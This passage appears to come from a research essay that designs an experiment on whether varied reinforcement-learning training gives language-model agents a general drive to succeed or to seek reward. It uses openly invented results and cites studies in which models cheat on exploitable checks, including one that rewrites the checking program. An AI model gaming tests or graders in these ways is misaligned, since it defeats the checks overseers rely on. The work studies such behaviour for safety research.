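Cut-offs can also make a gradual change look sudden. In an invented example, the grader gap rises in a straight line over five doses, from 10 points to 18, 26, 34 and 42. If researchers classify an agent as reward-seeking when its gap exceeds 30 points, no agents qualify at the first three doses and all do at the last two. Goddard and colleagues drew the borders between their three types of network at an error of 0.01. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) places the border between memorizing and generalizing at the diversity where a measure of the error gap reaches 5, and treats this as a rough estimate. Such borders are useful for summarizing results, but they don't show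 that anything changed suddenly.

A gradual rise in score can also hide a real switch. Suppose a drive affects only one of the 20 steps, where the agent decides whether to check its early results before ordering more stock. If agents go from never checking to always checking, their average score per step rises by only 5 points, which could easily be mistaken for ordinary improvement. Researchers should therefore report the completed tasks, the score per step and the one decision the drive should change.

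### How averaging can hide a jump

Suppose five agents differ only in their seeds, and each would switch from no drive to a full drive at a different dose (8, 16, 32, 64 or 128). In another five agents, the drive strengthens gradually and by the same amount in each agent. The table gives the strength of the drive in each agent as a percentage.

| Dose | Agents that switch | Agents that change gradually | Average of either group |
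|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 100, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 20 |
| 16 | 100, 100, 0, 0, 0 | 40, 40, 40, 40, 40 | 40 |
| 32 | 100, 100, 100, 0, 0 | 60, 60, 60, 60, 60 | 60 |
| 64 | 100, 100, 100, 100, 0 | 80, 80, 80, 80, 80 | 80 |
| 128 | 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 100 |

Both averages form the same straight line from 4 to 128 on a logarithmic axis. In the puzzle experiment by Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, most runs learned the general habit on all the test rules or on none, which is a reason to expect something like the first group.

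The opposite error comes from plotting one seed. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports on networks of many sizes that were trained to add numbers and then tested on longer sums than those in training. At many sizes, the seed determined whether a network fell into a high-scoring or a low-scoring group. A plot for a single seed looked smooth if neighbouring sizes fell in the same group and showed a breakthrough if they fell in different groups. Seeds that produced each kind of plot were easy to find.

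The same would happen in the diversity experiment, because an agent at dose 64 isn't a later version of the agent at dose 16. Each comes from its own training run, even if both runs use the same seed number. One seed could produce a drive at dose 16, none at dose 64 and a drive again at 256. Researchers should plot each agent as a separate point, without joining points from the same seed into a curve.

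Five seeds per dose are too few to show the two groups reliably. If half of all agents at a dose would develop a drive, there is a 6% chance that all five do or none does. If one in ten would, there is a 59% chance that none of the five does, and still a 12% chance with 20 seeds. Nguyen and Reddy could describe the split clearly because their networks were small enough to train hundreds of times. Researchers working with language models could save compute by first running five seeds at every dose, then adding seeds where the agents differ most.

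If the agents at one dose split into two groups, that wouldn't prove that a drive had appeared, either. When a test task depends on one habit, agents that learned it will succeed and the others will fail, so agents with only habits can split just as sharply.

### Reading a jump or a slope

A jump is worth explaining if it also appears in a score that gives credit for single steps, in separate agents and in copies saved at several points in training. It then suggests that some solution useful across many environments overtook more specific ones, which would count against the idea that every habit adds a little. The jump alone doesn't identify that solution, so researchers have to look at which measure jumped. Results from these small networks suggest that a new general method would produce a jump in the neutral skill score. If the difference in orders between the two versions of the warehouse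 jumps while skill rises smoothly, a change in what the agents pursue becomes more likely.

A smooth slope in the average is weak evidence against a drive, because the average can hide agents that switch at different doses. The regression experiments also found smooth slopes in networks that did change their method. A slope in every individual agent, with many at intermediate strengths, is stronger evidence. It would count against a drive that takes over completely once it gets ahead, but not against one whose influence grows in proportion to its advantage, as the generalizer's share does in Wurgaft and colleagues' formula.

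The drive model predicts that agents that start with a rarer drive will switch at higher doses. In Nguyen and Reddy's theory, the threshold for the look-up method also rises when the part of the network that does the looking up starts out weaker. Finding the predicted pattern would therefore support the idea that general and local solutions compete, but it would not show whether the general solution was a goal or a skill.

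## A worked experiment from design to verdict

*Physics of RL* ends with a proposal for testing its model on a model organism, which is a language model that researchers train to have a trait they want to study. The proposal has four stages:

1. Create environments in which reasoning about reward earns more than habits do.
2. Finetune the model until it reasons this way often enough for reinforcement learning to pick up the pattern.
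3. Train in each environment alone and measure how far the gains spread to the others.
4. Train on subsets of the environments and check whether larger subsets need less finetuning before the reasoning dominates.

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have carried out these stages. Yudelson and Ivanov came closest, but they trained at a single dose. The design below adapts the proposal for a small laboratory. Its costs are estimates, and all its results are invented.

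### Environments where working out success pays

In this design, an agent uses success reasoning when it first works out what counts as success and then acts on the answer. Reward-seeking is one form of this. Success reasoning can spread only if it earns extra reward, so the scoring rule has to vary within each environment. In the delivery game, for example, the agent earns points for delivering parcels in half of the episodes and for saving fuel in the other half. A clue in the town's notices shows which rule applies. An agent that always delivers as many parcels as possible does well in only half of the episodes.

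The clues can be modeled on the hints in EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, a report on about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploitable checks. The researchers hid a hint to each exploit in text that looked like a specification, a log or an error message. The clues in this experiment should also take many forms, because if they were always in a log, reading the log would become a habit that works in every environment.

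To measure the skill gap, researchers run the starting model twice in each environment, once telling it to work out the scoring rule first and once telling it to start playing immediately. They keep environments where the average rewards are close to 0.6 and 0.3, the values in the drive model's worked example. If the gap is too small, they rewrite the clue and test again.

### Raising the starting chance

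Khalifa and colleagues provide a precedent for the finetuning stage. They finetuned three small models on 2,000 example solutions each, of which 5%, 10% or 20% cheated, and then trained them by reinforcement learning. Larger shares of cheating examples made cheating start earlier in all three models, but the effect on the final cheating rate differed between models. One model reached about 80% with every share, while another levelled off at about 19% with the 5% share and at roughly 45–52% with the larger ones.

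Researchers should therefore vary the share of examples that show success reasoning, sample attempts from each finetuned copy, and keep the copies that use this reasoning in about 10%, 3% and 1% of attempts. Under the drive model, the estimated thresholds for these starting chances are 13, 46 and 139 environments, each between a different pair of neighbouring doses.

The examples should come from tasks outside the training pool and show many ways of working out a scoring rule. In the study by Khalifa and colleagues, the finetuned model that cheated most rewrote the checking program, while a smaller model that had learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone changed the target number. Although the models differed in size, this suggests that examples can teach a particular trick as well as a tendency to cheat.

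It is hard to decide which attempts contain success reasoning. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes model reasoning so layered that it permits "nearly any interpretation". A stricter criterion would count an attempt only if the agent names a scoring rule and then takes an action that makes sense under that rule but not under the alternative. Two people should label the same sample to check whether they agree.

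### Measuring spillover

Researchers next train a separate agent for each of the 16 kinds of environment, using a single environment of that kind, and test every agent in all 16. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) uses this design with six social environments and a 4-billion-parameter model. For each training environment, it reports the average change in performance in the other five. The agent trained in Marketplace did very well there, but its average performance in the other five barely changed, so success in one environment is a poor guide to how much the training helps in others.

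This stage needs a copy with a much higher starting chance, about 50%. In the drive model, a drive that starts at 3% in a single environment hardly grows before local skill catches up, so there would be almost no change to measure.

Measuring spillover matters more than the earlier estimates suggest. The threshold of 46 environments assumes that success reasoning spills over at 0.5 and habits not at all. If habits spill over at 0.01, the threshold rises to about 85. At 0.03, no number of environments cancels the head start of local skill at the first step of training. Sixteen runs couldn't measure spillover this precisely, so the main series has to cover a wide range of doses.

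### The main series

| Choice | Setting | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-OSS 20B, with a 3% starting chance | It carried a learned tendency over to new exploits without prompting |
| Doses | 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 | Equal ratios suit a threshold that nobody knows to within a factor of ten |
| Arms | Six agents per dose, on different nested sets where the pool allows | One lucky set or seed can't decide the result |
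| Practice | 500 updates of 256 attempts in every arm | Total training stays equal |
| Near test | New instances of training environments | It checks that training worked |
| Middle test | Familiar commands with new rules | It shows how far habits reach |
| Distant tests | A warehouse and a hospital rota, each in two versions with opposite costs | Neither shares commands or scoring with the pool |
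| Main measure | The change in behaviour between versions when left alone, as a percentage of the change when told the costs | It allows for differences in skill |
| Capability | Neutral skill score | It lets researchers compare equally skilled agents |
| Aim | Grader gap, at the two doses on either side of any jump | It shows whether the agents side with the grader |

The choice of model rests on a finetuning experiment by EleutherAI, which trained models on 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on 13 others. When told to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25% of cases and Qwen 3 32B fewer than 5%. Qwen 3 4B was too weak to study. GPT-OSS generalizes readily, so a positive result with it might not hold for Qwen.

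*A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) grades its tests in a similar way. It tests small models on new puzzles from familiar generators, the same kinds of puzzle on grids of a different size, and puzzles from a separate benchmark. *GlyphBench* (2026), a playground for training language models by reinforcement learning, could supply part of the training pool because researchers can change the training mixture while keeping the interface fixed, but the distant tests need a different interface.

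The distant tasks should also let an agent learn their costs through ordinary play. In a number-guessing test, Yudelson and Ivanov's models took the highest-reward action once they had found it by chance, but they rarely explored. An agent that never explores could have a drive and still fail. In the warehouse, the result of every order shows what empty shelves and unsold stock cost. Yudelson and Ivanov suspected that a slight penalty on length had discouraged exploration, so this design has no length penalty.

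With 500 updates, an agent at dose 256 sees only about 31 problems from each environment. But a drive that starts at 3% should still succeed at least once in about a quarter of the 8,000 groups of attempts, far more than the 80 or so that were enough in the puzzle experiment by Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues.

### Forecasting onset before paying for full runs

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) presents a simulator that forecasts when reward hacking will take over a training run. The paper defines onset as the first update at which at least half of the sampled attempts cheat.

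For each training problem, the simulator stores the chances that an attempt will be correct, cheat or do neither. At each simulated update, it draws attempts from those chances and compares their rewards within each problem, as the real algorithm does. It then adjusts the chances for every problem in the pool, because cheating on one problem can make cheating on another more likely. It estimates the strength of these effects from a few real runs. Repeating the simulation gives a range of possible onsets.

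Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters and used it to forecast eight training recipes for a model with 4 billion. They then ran each recipe ten times. The simulator's forecasts of the median onset had an average error of 11.3%. Using five real runs of a recipe to predict five other runs of the same recipe gave a larger average error, 23.5%. One recipe, with a low learning rate, had zero error for both methods, probably because its runs never reached onset and Deng and colleagues recorded the onset of such runs as the last update. Without that recipe, the simulator is still more accurate, with an average error of 12.9% compared with 26.9%.

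The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours and a single run of the larger model about 49, so the simulator pays for itself once it replaces three large runs. Savings matter for the diversity experiment, which needs 82 runs:

| Part of the experiment | Runs |
|---|---|
| Single environments, to measure spillover | 16 |
| Main series | 30 |
| Other starting chances | 18 |
| Sham arms | 12 |
| An extra dose near the jump | 6 |

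At the rate Deng and colleagues report for their larger model, 500 updates take about 127 GPU-hours, so the whole experiment would take over 10,000 GPU-hours and the main series alone about 3,800. GPT-OSS 20B would probably take more per run. Deng and colleagues used about 9,000 GPU-hours for their 325 runs.

A laboratory could adapt the simulator to track success reasoning instead of cheating and estimate whether onset is likely within 500 updates at each dose. If the forecast onset for dose 64 is update 900, the laboratory can lengthen its runs or choose a higher starting chance before training 30 agents.

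The forecast would go beyond the conditions in which the method was tested. All eight target recipes used the same problem pool as the reference runs and differed from them in model size, the order of problems, the number of attempts per problem or the learning rate. None reduced the number of kinds of environment. The simulator also learns only from problems that a run trains on, so it would learn nothing about spillover between environments from the 16 single-environment runs. Its reference runs would have to mix environments, with a model capable enough to reason about success. The simulator also doesn't forecast behaviour on a distant task, so it can help decide which runs to do but can't replace them.

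Two of the findings affect the design. A higher initial cheating rate did not always lead to earlier onset, so the copies with 10%, 3% and 1% starting chances should come from the same model and the same style of examples. Training on easy problems first also led to earlier onset than many other orders did. Under adaptive difficulty, agents at low doses reach hard problems sooner, so a drive could appear earlier or later for reasons unrelated to variety.

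### How many seeds

*Measuring Language Transfer in Robot Policies* (2026) shows how one seed can mislead. It tests robot-control models that learned to follow instructions in Greek. In the first runs, training on more varied phrasing seemed to raise success on an independent set of translations from 17.8% to 39.6%. With more seeds, success ranged from 17.8% to 55.4% without the extra variety and from 39.6% to 71.4% with it. Because the ranges overlapped, the researchers withdrew the claim that variety had raised success. They call a dose series run with only one seed "directional".

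Suppose researchers in the diversity experiment set a threshold of 50% on the main measure. An agent passes if, left alone, it makes at least half the adjustment it makes when told the costs. With three seeds per arm, no agent passes at dose 16 and all three pass at dose 64. If dose made no difference, any three of the six agents would be equally likely to be the ones that pass. Only one of the 20 possible sets of three consists entirely of dose-64 agents, so the one-sided Fisher exact probability is 1/20.

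| Seeds per arm | None cross at the lower dose, all cross at the higher | None cross at the lower dose, all but one cross at the higher |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/20 | 1/5 |
| 4 | 1/70 | 1/14 |
| 5 | 1/252 | 1/42 |
| 6 | 1/924 | 1/132 |

Five doses give four neighbouring pairs to compare, and each comparison adds a chance of a false alarm. Dividing the usual significance limit of 1/20 by four to account for this gives 1/80 for each comparison. Three or four seeds per dose can't meet this limit even with a perfect split. Five can, but only if every agent behaves as expected. Six is the smallest number that allows one exception.

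The exception matters because when agents are near a threshold, some tend to cross it and others don't. Suppose no agent crosses at the lower dose and each agent at the higher dose has a 90% chance of crossing. The experiment then detects the difference 59% of the time with five seeds and 89% of the time with six. If the chance of crossing is 80%, those detection rates fall to 33% and 66%.

This test shows that two doses differ, not that the change is sudden.

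### Fitting curves to the results

The table gives invented scores on the main measure for the warehouse task.

| Dose | Scores of the six agents (%) | Average | Agents above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 16 | 3, 4, 5, 7, 8, 27 | 9 | 0 |
| 64 | 12, 78, 80, 83, 86, 87 | 71 | 5 |
| 256 | 92, 94, 95, 96, 96, 97 | 95 | 6 |

Doses 16 and 64 differ clearly (p = 1/132). To see what kind of curve describes the averages, researchers can leave out one dose, fit each curve to the other four and check how well it predicts the missing one. This guards against choosing a flexible curve that matches the doses it was fitted to but predicts others badly.

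The step jumps from a low level to a high level. The logistic curve is an S-shape from 0% to 100% on a logarithmic dose axis, with an adjustable midpoint and steepness. The habit model gives two coverage curves, one for a task that needs one habit and one for a task that needs three at once. All fits minimize squared error.

| Dose left out | Actual average | Step | Logistic | Coverage, one habit | Coverage, three habits |
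|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 16 | 9 | 3 or 83 | 23 | 26 | 8 |
| 64 | 71 | 5 or 95 | 57 | 46 | 75 |
| 256 | 95 | 71 | 98 | 98 | 100 |
| Average error | | 12 to 34 | 7 | 10 | 3 |

The curve that predicts best assumes that agents only collect habits. A researcher who had compared only the step, the logistic curve and the one-habit curve would have chosen the logistic, and might have taken its steep middle as a sign that a drive had formed. Before seeing the data, researchers should decide how many habits the coverage curve may use, because trying one, two and three habits and keeping the best amounts to fitting an extra parameter.

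The curves also don't show how agents differ at the same dose. At dose 64, the average is 71%, but five of the six agents score about 80% or more and one scores 12%.

#### What a missing dose costs

Leaving out dose 1 or dose 4 makes little difference, because every curve stays within 4 points of the actual average. Without dose 64, the step could fall anywhere between 16 and 256. The drive model's estimates of 46 environments for a 3% starting chance and 139 for a 1% starting chance would then both fit the results. Six more runs at dose 64 remove that ambiguity, while six more at dose 1 would add almost nothing.

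An extra arm at dose 32 would narrow the position of the jump further. Its average wouldn't separate the smooth curves, which predict 34% (logistic), 39% (one habit) and 31% (three habits). But about half of its agents should cross the line, so researchers could compare which agents cross on each of the two distant tasks, the warehouse and the hospital rota. An agent with one general drive should cross on both, whereas if the tasks depend on unrelated habits, different agents should cross on each. When three of six agents cross on each task, the chance that they are the same three is 1/20 if the tasks are unrelated. More skilled agents would also cross on both, so researchers should check that the three don't have higher neutral skill scores than the rest.

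### Does variety lower the starting chance needed?

The main series uses a 3% starting chance. Three more arms test the last stage of the proposal in *Physics of RL*. Each cell in this invented table shows how many of six agents cross the line on the warehouse task.

| Starting chance | Dose 16 | Dose 64 | Dose 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | not run | not run |
| 3% | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| 1% | not run | 0 | 5 |

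With 16 environments, the agents need a starting chance somewhere between 3% and 10%. With 64 they need between 1% and 3%, and with 256 they need 1% or less. The drive model predicts this pattern, and each comparison between neighbouring cells that brackets a change has a probability of 1/132.

The coverage curves do not predict this pattern, because in the habit model the chance of learning a useful habit depends on the environments, not on how often the model reasoned about success beforehand. The finetuning examples could still have taught habits that help in the warehouse. Researchers can check by testing the three finetuned copies before reinforcement learning, when all of them should score close to zero if the examples taught no such habits. Even if they do, a rare general skill would still fit the pattern.

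### A decision table written before the data

The laboratory should fix the following definitions and file them with the analysis plan:

- A jump means that two neighbouring doses differ with a Fisher probability of 1/80 or less, and that no more than one agent in any arm scores between 25% and 75%.
- A slope means that the average rises by at least 20 points from the lowest dose to the highest without meeting the definition of a jump.
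- An effect is distant if it appears on both the warehouse and the rota, and near if it appears only on tasks that share commands with the training pool.
- An effect survives matching if more than half of it remains when researchers compare equally skilled agents, and also when they subtract the rise in the sham arms, which have the variety but no extra reward for success reasoning.

For a slope, researchers compare the lowest dose with the highest. For a jump, they compare the two doses on either side of it.

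| Shape | Transfer | Survives matching? | Drive | Local habits | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump | Distant | Yes | Supported, if the same agents cross on both distant tasks | | |
| Jump | Distant | No | | | A new general skill would look the same |
| Jump | Near | Yes | | Favoured: a combination of habits can produce the jump | |
| Jump | Near | No | | Favoured: skill in familiar settings explains it | |
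| Slope | Distant | Yes | | | A drive may be growing gradually, or habits may reach further than expected |
| Slope | Distant | No | | | General capability explains the rise |
| Slope | Near | Yes | | Favoured: coverage predicts this | |
| Slope | Near | No | | Favoured: practice on similar tasks explains it | |
| Flat | None | Not applicable | | | The threshold may lie above 256 |

Only one row deliberately supports a drive, because habits or general skill can also produce most of the other patterns. The criteria for habits are looser, since the near rows also include agents whose drive works only in familiar settings.

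In the invented results, the jump occurs between doses 16 and 64 on both distant tasks. On the warehouse task, the two doses originally differ by 62 points. When researchers train the dose-16 agents further, until their neutral skill matches that of the dose-64 agents, their average rises from 9% to 17% and the difference falls to 54 points. The sham arms average 8% at dose 16 and 19% at dose 64, and subtracting that 11-point rise from the original 62 leaves 51. Both 54 and 51 are more than half of 62, so the effect survives matching.

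The verdict then depends on the agents at dose 32. The same three cross on both the warehouse task and the rota. Their average neutral skill score is 55%, compared with 56% for the other three. The laboratory would conclude that varied training gave GPT-OSS 20B a general drive to succeed, at least with this pool and this finetuning. If three different agents had crossed on the rota, the same jump would have counted as undecided.

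The grader gap then shows what the drive is aimed at. Suppose the gap is 6 points at dose 16 and 9 at dose 64, but about 80 at both doses when researchers instruct the agents to please the grader. The agents can tell what the grader prefers but mostly don't act on it unless instructed to, so the drive is probably aimed at the task. If the gap had risen to 60 at dose 64, the verdict in the decision table would have been the same, but the agent would have been a reward-seeker.
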